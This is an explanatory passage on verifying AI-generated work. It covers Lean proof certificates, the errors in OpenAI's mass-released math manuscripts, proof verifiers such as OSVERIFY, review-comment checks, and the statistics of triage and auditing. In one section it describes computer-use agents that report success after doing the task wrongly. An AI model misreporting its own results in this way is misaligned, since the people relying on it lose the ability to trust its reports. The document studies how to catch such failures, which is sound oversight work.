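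Statcheck, a free program by Epskamp and Nuijten, does this check automatically. It searches a paper for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value, and flags reported values that don't match after allowing for rounding. It also marks errors that move a result across the .05 threshold. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016). Half of the papers with results in the standard format had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion.

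The dispute over statcheck is mostly about false alarms. Researchers who run several tests often raise their p-values because each extra test adds another chance of a fluke. With three tests, they might multiply each p-value by three, turning .015 into .045. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist, pointed out that statcheck would flag the corrected value as an error and accept .015 from a researcher who had wrongly omitted the correction. Nuijten and colleagues replied that corrections could not explain the high error rate they had found. They compared statcheck with hand-checked results and put its recall between 85.3% and 100% and its false-alarm rate between 0% and 4%, depending on the settings and on how they counted such cases. These rates cover only results statcheck could read, and it skips any that don't follow the standard format.

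Even with a 4% false-alarm rate, many flags can be false if errors are rare. With the worst of these figures, about 70% of flags would be right if one p-value in ten were wrong, but only about 18% if one in a hundred were. False flags matter more if nobody checks them before publishing them. In 2016 Hartgerink posted automatic statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society objected, partly because false alarms could harm researchers' reputations.

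Flags do less harm during peer review, because the researchers can explain a correct result before the paper appears. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that had adopted statcheck and two similar journals that hadn't. The prevalence of inconsistent p-values, including those that changed whether a result counted as significant, fell much faster at the journals that used statcheck.

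That is good evidence that fewer of these errors were published. It isn't conclusive, because the journals chose whether to adopt the program, and those that did may have become stricter in other ways. The researchers also used statcheck to count the errors, so they missed any in results it can't read. And a p-value can match its test statistic even if someone ran the wrong test or entered the wrong data.

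### Checking every step of a proof

Statcheck can recompute a p-value but can't assess the argument around it. A proof assistant can check a whole argument if someone has written it in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or a model writes a statement and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or a theorem it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

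A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, and it doesn't matter how unreliable its producer is. Reviewers have to trust the kernel and check that the proof contains no unproved placeholders or extra axioms, which Lean can list for them. As with Claude's 70-page proof, they have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. The organisers of a leaderboard run by Lean divide the work the same way. They carefully review each new problem that people submit and have a program check the solutions.

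This can save a lot of reading. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, AxiomMath, a company that builds AI for mathematics, says its AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. That is too much code for anyone to review by hand. A kernel can check the proofs instead, but someone still has to check that the definitions and theorems match the original.

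Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Computational Complexity, they released three results with Lean proofs in September 2026 but held back another because its verification wasn't finished.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

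In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by one of its models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model wrote a Lean proof for every argument. The paper is 249 pages long, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, whose writers say they are not qualified to judge the results. Lean lets them confirm that the formal proofs are valid without that expertise, but they would need it to judge whether the results are new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which no proof checker could have detected.

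The next release was much larger and came with less checking. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 216 have no Lean proof.

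OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on that argument (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised and suspected people would find more errors. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, but only if someone had written the argument in Lean.

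Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The answer would help show how much checking OpenAI had left to others. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

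Little seems to have been settled since. At the end of November, Infobae still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It reported that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts whose faults undermined their conclusions, but it gave no count of results that outside mathematicians had confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs without a Lean version. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

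If an expert needed a week to check each of the remaining 216 results, checking them all would take more than four years of full-time work. Some may take longer because the writing is uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof would at least let a reader establish that a badly written result was true.

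### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The proof in a paper can also differ from the one in its Lean version. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 both as a written paper and as Lean code. The formalisation took 17 hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) showed that the paper and the code contain different proofs. Hansen's team noticed this only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

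This probably doesn't mean that the result is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code if its formal statement is right. But the code doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct, and mathematicians have been trying to learn from the paper.

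Hansen also argues that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem. A program could still translate a particular paper faithfully, but in practice a person has to compare the translation with the original, or at least compare the statement in each.

Comparing statements takes far less reading than comparing proofs, but it is easy to get wrong. Some of Lean's conventions differ from a textbook's. With whole numbers that can't be negative, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a book can therefore mean something different in Lean. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime above 2 ends in 7" is provable because there are no even primes above 2.

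Experts make mistakes of this kind too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, includes a history of corrections. In April 2026 its maintainers closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement involving an empty domain. In June they removed a version that joined several alternatives with "or", and when it reappeared in July they removed it again. The "or" was a problem because a proof that the equations either always behave well or sometimes don't would settle nothing. The maintainers keep short Lean files that exploit known loopholes. Once they fix a statement, the file that exploited it should stop working, so they can test the correction without relying on another careful reading.

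A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than its announcement claims. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, in which a series of approximations has some limit, about which little is known. The official description of the problem excludes such proofs unless they also establish certain properties of the limit. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection doesn't depend on an error in the Lean proof.

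A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the committee's assessments of this result mainly check whether the Lean code matches the plain-language claims. The manuscript behind those claims is 1,147 pages long, but the sentence excluding weak existence is on page 12 of the problem's official description.

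## How are errors flagged where no exact check exists?

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in Lean. For a proof in ordinary English, a translated letter or a comment on a paper, a verifier has to estimate how likely an error is. It gives each item a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold for flagging.

### Words the model was unsure about

The score that takes the least extra work to get comes from the tool itself. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for everything it could write next. A program can record these probabilities and flag the words that got low ones. For example, the German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank. A model translating "Sie saß auf der Bank" ("She sat on the bench") might give "bank" a probability of 55% and "bench" 40%, and write "She sat on the bank". A program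 that flags every word below 60% would show the translator this mistake.

A low probability can also mean that there are two good ways to say something. If "large" and "big" each get 45%, the program flags whichever one the model writes, although either word would be correct. But a model can also assign a high probability to a mistake. A company's half-year revenue often appears next to its quarterly revenue in the filing, so a model could copy the wrong one into the analyst's brief at 99%, and the program would not flag it.

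In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 ways of marking errors in machine translations across 12 translation directions. They focused on methods that use the translation model's uncertainty or other internal signals, because these need no training on errors that people have marked. They concluded that such methods have unused potential, and that methods trained on human markings have shortcomings when people disagree about what counts as an error. A flag may be right by one translator's markings and false by another's, so a published recall figure based on one person's markings could change if someone else marked the errors.

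### Asking a model many times

Word probabilities reveal little about whether an argument is valid. To check this, a verifier can give a language model the whole solution and ask whether it is right. The answer often changes between runs, so a common method is to ask, say, 16 times and use the share of "reject" votes as the score.

Nie and colleagues tested voting using gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak OpenAI model. Their test set, Putnam100, contains 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. They count valid solutions as positives, so their "true negative rate" is the share of invalid solutions that were flagged, and their "false negative rate" is the share of valid solutions that were wrongly flagged.

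A lower cut-off catches more invalid solutions but also flags more valid ones. When one reject vote out of 16 was enough to flag a solution, the verifier flagged more than 10% of the valid solutions. Requiring all 16 votes kept the false-alarm rate within 5%, but the verifier then caught only 19.7% of the invalid solutions. The best cut-offs for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% caught 38.4% and 45.5% of the invalid solutions, respectively. No cut-off could catch any invalid solutions without false alarms, because the model voted unanimously against at least one valid solution.

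More votes soon stop helping. Going from 16 votes to 64 changed recall on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7%, and on a set of research-level problems it stayed at 35.6%. Extra votes measure more precisely how often the model tends to reject a proof, but they can't correct that tendency. For example, a model might reject a clumsy but valid proof 70% of the time and a smooth but invalid one 60% of the time. With five votes, the invalid proof may by chance be rejected more often. With a thousand, the rejection rates settle close to 70% and 60%, and the valid proof reliably looks worse.

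### OSVERIFY

An AI-written proof in the Hard2Verify collection shows that an error can be hard to find but easy to confirm. The problem concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The proof claims that every cut must run right across the large rectangle. Experts had marked the proof as valid, but this claim is false. If one wide rectangle lies on top of two narrower ones side by side, the cut between the lower two stops at the wide one. Anyone pointed to the claim can refute it with a small drawing.

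OSVERIFY, the system that Nie and colleagues built at Stanford University, therefore searches for errors and judges them in separate steps:

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too short. With the whole solution and the two halves, this gives up to seven nested pieces.
2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors, quoting the text and explaining why the error would sink the solution. It also receives the problem and the complete solution, so that a step doesn't look wrong merely because its context is missing.
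3. In a separate query, the model receives one proposed error and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial, where substantial means real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times, and the share of "substantial" votes is the score of that error.
4. The solution gets the score of its worst error. OSVERIFY flags it if that score reaches the cut-off, and passes it if there are no proposed errors.

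Judging a proof by its worst error makes sense because one fatal mistake ruins a proof, but it also makes false alarms more likely as the search gets more thorough. If the search finds ten imaginary errors in a valid proof and each has a 1% chance of getting past the third step, the proof has nearly a 10% chance of rejection. This is probably why repeated votes are more useful here when the limit on false alarms is strict. On the research-level problems, with no false alarms allowed, increasing the votes per error from 10 to 30 raised recall from 38.7% to 56.5%.

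The scores mentioned earlier, 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging proposed errors, are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

The rise is large, but the two numbers come from different tasks. People had labelled whole solutions as valid or invalid, while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial. The 0.90 also covers only errors that the first two steps had proposed. It supports the division of labour but doesn't measure how well OSVERIFY separates valid solutions from invalid ones.

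### How much OSVERIFY improved on voting

Tests of the complete system are better evidence. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method caught when false alarms were limited to 5%. Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems.

| Test set | Model | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
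|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100 | gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | not tested |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | not tested |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | not tested |

On Hard2Verify with gpt-oss-120b, voting let through 30.8% of the invalid solutions and OSVERIFY let through 15.3%, so an expert would have about half as many invalid solutions to read. OSVERIFY reduced this number by 52% on Putnam100 and 34% on FirstProof-Eval. The average reduction over the three sets is 46%, the figure Nie and colleagues give in their summary. It rises to 57% with the trained validator. For gpt-5-mini, the average is only about 35%, mainly because voting already did well on Hard2Verify. These reductions are relative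 to voting, and the expert's total reading also depends on how many of the candidates are valid.

The trained validator is a version of gpt-oss-120b that Nie and colleagues trained on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when it correctly decided whether an error was substantial. The training helped most on Putnam100. It did not help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained validator already confirmed a substantial error in nearly every invalid solution where the search had found one. Catching the remaining invalid solutions would require a better search, and there is some evidence that one is possible. PFBV, an older verifier that checks a proof block by block, caught 89.6% of the invalid Hard2Verify solutions when its judgements were combined by voting. The figure rose to 94.4% when the OSVERIFY validator tested the errors that PFBV raised, while OSVERIFY itself caught 84.7%.

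The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one, and a single awkward proof can move the cut-off. Putnam100's valid solutions come from the official archive and its invalid ones from language models, so a verifier might tell some of them apart by style. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because AI models wrote all its solutions, and the gains over voting were smaller there in percentage points.

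The cut-offs behind the table came from the test sets themselves, so Nie and colleagues also ran a more realistic trial, choosing the cut-off on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, OSVERIFY flagged 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting flagged nothing, because even flagging only on a unanimous vote would have exceeded the limit. With a target of 10%, OSVERIFY flagged 47 invalid solutions and voting flagged 17.

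This trial is the best evidence for the method, although it covers only one of the test sets and has the same problem with style. More computing power alone doesn't explain the gain, since voting reached 41.4% and OSVERIFY 86.2% when both could process about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per Putnam solution.

Nie and colleagues wanted to imitate research in which the problem is too hard for the verifier, so they used weak models. The newest models might have solved the problems themselves. Using weak models was reasonable, but it leaves open how much OSVERIFY would add to a model that is already good at judging whole proofs.

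### Errors in real papers

For real papers, Nie and colleagues switched to leading commercial models. They claim that OSVERIFY found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, that OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and that experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) repeats the claim, but refers readers to OSVERIFY's own website for the details. Neither source reports how many flags the experts dismissed, so the precision is unknown.

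*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft, but OSVERIFY then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and OSVERIFY caught a major error that an AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired it and three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVERIFY then caught a second error that invalidated the proof.

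These cases suggest that a structured search can find errors that repeated general reviews miss, even with an older model. They can't establish recall, because a collection of successes leaves out the flawed papers that OSVERIFY passed. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Shurui Liu is an author of both the Manin paper and the OSVERIFY paper.

### Testing the premises of a comment

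A review comment on a scientific paper is much shorter than a proof, and it can be checked against the paper. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for comments that misstate what a paper contains. In one real comment, the reviewer complained that the researchers had tested their method only on Gopher, which was not publicly available, but an appendix to the paper reported results with a public model, OPT-6B.

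Many comments imply claims without stating them. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper reports no such test. In PremiseCheck, the language model GPT-5.5 first rewrites the comment as one to six explicit premises, without seeing the paper. A much cheaper model called Jev then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true. Jev is a decision model, which outputs only a probability for a given statement. The comment's score is the lowest of its premises' probabilities.

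Like OSVERIFY, PremiseCheck divides the work and lets the worst part decide. OSVERIFY has to guess where the errors might be, whereas PremiseCheck tests every premise it has extracted. Some premises rely on general knowledge, such as "method Y is a standard baseline", and the paper may neither support nor contradict them. Jev therefore first decides which premises the paper can settle, and answers a different question about the others. Skipping this step lowered AUROC from 61.8 to 58.8 on a sample of machine-learning reviews. (Song and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so 50 is guessing.)

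The results on 9,267 comments were modest. On reviews of language-processing papers, PremiseCheck scored 63.0, meaning that it rated a wrong comment as more suspicious than a correct one only 63% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 by reading the whole paper for every comment, at about twice the cost. On machine-learning and natural-science reviews, PremiseCheck scored 68.7 and 67.5, also close to GPT-5.5. Jev alone scored 49.9 on the language-processing reviews, so the rewriting was essential.

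The comments that PremiseCheck scores as most suspicious may still be worth checking. In the language-processing reviews, 4.8% of all comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck scored as most suspicious, so roughly 10% to 14% of those contained one. GPT-5.5 had a similar AUROC but did little better than random in that range. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that are irrelevant to a person with time to read only a few flags.

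Song and colleagues also simulated a conference organiser who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Among papers with at least one erroneous comment, these three included an error for 40% of papers when PremiseCheck processed all the comments in a review together, and for 29% when GPT-5.5 did the same. Each flag comes with the premise that the paper seems to contradict, so the organiser can look for one fact.

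Three annotators traced a sample of PremiseCheck's failures. In the language-processing reviews, 58% of the false alarms came from the rewriting step, where a premise added to or changed what the comment claimed. Among the errors PremiseCheck missed, the annotators thought 40% had questionable labels, so its true recall may be somewhat higher than measured.

### Did the computer-use agent finish the job?

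A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or other program by clicking and typing. Someone might ask it to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The agent may report success after buying the wrong product. To be sure, a person has to go through the record of its actions and screenshots, which can run to hundreds of steps.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that flags errors where no exact check exists. It breaks the task into separate criteria before it looks at what the agent did, because a model that wrote and scored the criteria in a single query tended to fit them to the agent's behaviour. The verifier then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and compares them with the agent's account. In a task involving face wash,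 this comparison showed that the agent had recorded the brand name Cardon as "Caron". A further step checks for anything the agent did that nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty.

Rosset and colleagues compared this system, the Universal Verifier, with two older verifiers on runs that people had judged. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for 140 runs judged by the researchers' own annotators, and the second is for 106 runs judged by outside annotators.

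| Verifier | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier caught 99% of failures in the first set of runs and 92% in the second, with false-alarm rates of 32% and 31%. In their original form, the older verifiers accepted between 22% and 60% of the failed runs. Part of the difference comes from the newer model, GPT-5.2. When the older verifiers used it, they accepted far fewer failures but also rejected more successes. On the first set, the Universal Verifier still accepted fewer failures and rejected fewer successes than they did. On the second set, it accepted far fewer failures but rejected more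 successes.

The 8% is a better guide to future performance than the 1%, because the developer repeatedly used the first 140 runs to improve the system. Even 8% can be a lot when most runs fail. In the second set, fewer than one run in five succeeded, and the published rates imply that more than a third of the runs the verifier accepted had failed. Someone who used the verifier for triage and never checked the accepted runs would receive many unfinished jobs.

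Rosset and colleagues took human judgement as the standard, which was not very stable. When the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had detected failures that the annotators missed, but a persuasive explanation might also have swayed some people who were right the first time.

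### Does a second model catch the first one's errors?

OSVERIFY normally uses one model both to propose errors and to judge them. In everyday use, people may also ask a model to check its own draft. The tool and the verifier may then share a blind spot, a kind of error that both tend to miss. If a model misreads a column heading when drafting the analyst's brief, another copy may misread the same heading when checking the figure.

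*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used 12 models, the three smallest from each of four model families, to check their own and each other's answers. The models too often accepted wrong answers that they or other models in their family had produced. When a model checked answers from a different family, it accepted more wrong ones the more similar the two models were. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from another family. A verifier's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much it would help, because that also depended on which model's work it was checking.

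Models from different companies can also produce similar reviews. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human peer reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Pairs of AI reviews overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews.

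Overlap between the points that reviews raise is only indirect evidence of what they miss. Two good reviews should overlap if a paper has one obvious fault, and every model here was told to raise at most five points. But Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that human reviewers did not share, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's usual methods. A third or fourth AI review would probably not correct those weaknesses. The AI reviews did add to the human ones, since human reviewers had not raised about a quarter of their points.

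### Counting what two models catch

*When Does a Second Model Help?* provides a more direct test, because the experimenter knew where the errors were. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors of different kinds were then planted in each, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Claude and models from other developers reviewed the work in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced it. A program compared their findings with the list of 150 planted errors.

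In the main comparison, Claude's review matched 56 of the 150 errors and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together matched only 64 (42.7%).

If the two models had caught errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common (150 × 56/150 × 64/150) and caught about 96 between them. They caught the same errors more often than that, and 65 errors escaped both. The models may share a defect, or some errors may be easier to spot than others. Either way, a reviewer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect about 54 errors to remain, 11 too few. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors caught only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

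The advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, with its independence from Claude adding little. Two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair matched 82 on the same material, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a different developer, did no better than Claude checking its own work. The kind of work also seemed to matter, since Claude reviewed code better than the other models did, but every outside model reviewed the tutorials better than Claude.

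Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was the least effective method. Its recall averaged 22.7% and its precision 21.0%, compared with 27.1% and 31.5% for a single Claude review in a new session. Of the nine alternatives compared with that single review, only this one differed significantly.

The 56.7% figure calls for caution. It came from the luckiest pairing tried, and other runs of the same two models reached as little as 44.7%. The study has a single author, who could not check the Claude records against raw output and excluded one run because its findings might not have been genuine. The matching program could credit a finding just for naming the right line. It also compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's successes. When the author repeated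 the comparison on another collection of AI errors, adding a different model improved recall by only 0.5 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

A second model also gives people more false alarms to dismiss. On average, reviews by the outside models contained about four findings that matched no planted error and only one or two that did. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults. But in a rough estimate based on a keyword search, about 9% of the unmatched findings seemed to come from gaps in the checking model's knowledge, most often when it said that a feature or tool didn't exist.

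Reading only the findings that a model labels serious would not solve the problem. A reviewer who did this would still read 55% of the outside models' unmatched findings, which were marked major or critical, and would miss the 30% of correct findings marked minor.

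## How much human review can a verifier remove?

A verifier's recall, its false-alarm rate, and the share of results that are wrong determine how much reading it saves and how many errors it misses. Both amounts vary a great deal from one job to another, even with the same verifier.

### Triage on 1,000 results

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each one. Checking everything takes 100 hours. A verifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 wrong results and 95 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 135 flags, with a precision of about 30%. If the reviewer checks only those, review takes 13.5 hours, and the other 865 results, including 10 wrong ones, are released without review.

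Reviewing the flagged results finds many more errors than a spot check of the same size, since 135 results picked at random would contain only about seven of the errors. But 10 errors escape even if the reviewer catches every error in the flagged results. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors they look at would let 5 through after reading everything, and 14 with triage (10 in the unread results and 4 in the flagged ones).

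To judge whether saving 86.5 hours justifies accepting 10 more errors, Lijo proposes reporting a break-even cost, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that escape. Here it is about 8.7 hours, so triage saves time overall if dealing with an escaped error takes less than that on average. Lijo puts the break-even cost at only 47 minutes for the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it.

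The base rate changes all of these numbers. In the table, recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, and the reviewer catches every error they look at:

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Flags | Precision | Review time | Escaped errors | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 10.7 hours | 2 | 45 hours |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 13.5 hours | 10 | 8.7 hours |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 24 hours | 40 | 1.9 hours |
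| 500 | 450 | 89% | 45 hours | 100 | 33 minutes |

When errors are rare, nearly all the remaining review work comes from false alarms. Even if every result were correct, the verifier would flag 100 of them, and the reviewer would spend ten hours checking them. With 10 wrong results, halving the false-alarm rate would cut the review from 10.7 hours to under six, while raising recall to 100% would add 12 minutes and catch the two errors the verifier now misses. When half the results are wrong, triage doesn't seem worthwhile unless errors are very easy to fix.

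The first row may be too optimistic, because a better tool's few mistakes can be harder to spot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared programs written by 17 language models. A basic set of tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, so the same tests' recall fell from 98.5% to 69%. For verifiers that give scores, choosing a new threshold for each model removed a similar difference. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust, so anyone who switches to a better tool has to measure the verifier's recall again.

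### Auditing the unflagged results

In a real batch, nobody knows that the unflagged pile contains 10 errors, so someone has to check a random sample of it to estimate the number.

If someone checks about 300 random results from a large set and finds no errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because a sample of 299 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time if 1% of the results were wrong (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). At that confidence level, the number of error-free checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out. At six minutes each, 300 checks take 30 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing the flags. This brings the total to 43.5 hours, still less than half the time needed to check everything.

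In this example the claim would be false, since 10 errors in 865 is 1.2%. The audit would very probably reveal that, because a sample of 300 would contain three or four of the errors on average, and none only about 1.4% of the time. (For a single pile of this size, about 245 clean audits would be enough, because the sample would cover more than a quarter of the pile. The figure of 300 is for a very large pile or a continuing stream of work.)

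A pile can also fail the audit when its error rate is acceptable. If the true rate were 0.5%, half the limit, all 300 audits would come back clean only 22% of the time. After finding one error, the auditor would need a sample of about 473 with no other errors to make the same claim. Stricter claims soon take too long to verify. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, or 300 hours, which is three times as long as checking the whole batch.

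The auditing workload is easier to manage when similar batches keep arriving, because it can be spread out. Thirty audits a week for ten weeks take three hours a week and provide the same evidence as 300 at once, as long as the tool, the verifier and the kind of work stay the same. The evidence is weaker if the auditor misses errors. If the auditor misses one in ten, 300 clean audits rule out an error rate of about 1.1%, rather than 1%.

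### Reviews for each valid result

Using the same verifier as a filter would work poorly on these 1,000 results. The reviewer would still have to read the 865 results that passed, saving only 13.5 hours, and the system would discard 95 correct results. Filtering works better when few results are correct.

Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of candidates a person has to read for each valid one that survives the filter. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, TNR the verifier's recall and FNR its false-alarm rate. Out of N candidates:

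- Np(1 − FNR) valid ones pass.
- N(1 − p)(1 − TNR) invalid ones pass.

The person reads both groups. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones that pass gives

reviews per valid result kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

Suppose 1% of 10,000 AI-written proofs are valid. Without a verifier, an expert reads 100 proofs for each valid one. A verifier that rejects 80% of the invalid proofs (its recall) and 5% of the valid ones (its false-alarm rate) passes 1,980 invalid proofs and 95 valid ones, so the expert reads about 22 proofs for each valid one. With 90% recall the expert reads about 11, and with 99% about 2.

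Most verifiers for research-level proofs are not very good. OSVERIFY caught 58% of the invalid solutions on the research-level test set. At that recall, an expert would still have to read about 45 proofs to find each valid one, compared with 68 if the verifier used voting.

A verifier can save the expert a lot of reading and still be a bad filter if it discards many valid proofs. If 1% of proofs were valid, a verifier that flagged 99% of the invalid ones and half of the valid ones would leave the expert only about three proofs to read for each valid one kept. This is why Nie and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate first. Their results also suggest that losing valid proofs sometimes brings little benefit. On the research-level set, OSVERIFY with its trained validator caught 57.8% of invalid solutions with no false alarms, and 62.3% when the false-alarm limit was 5%. With 1% of proofs valid,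 the looser limit would reduce the expert's reading only from about 43 proofs to 40 for each valid one kept. The set is small, so the difference is uncertain.

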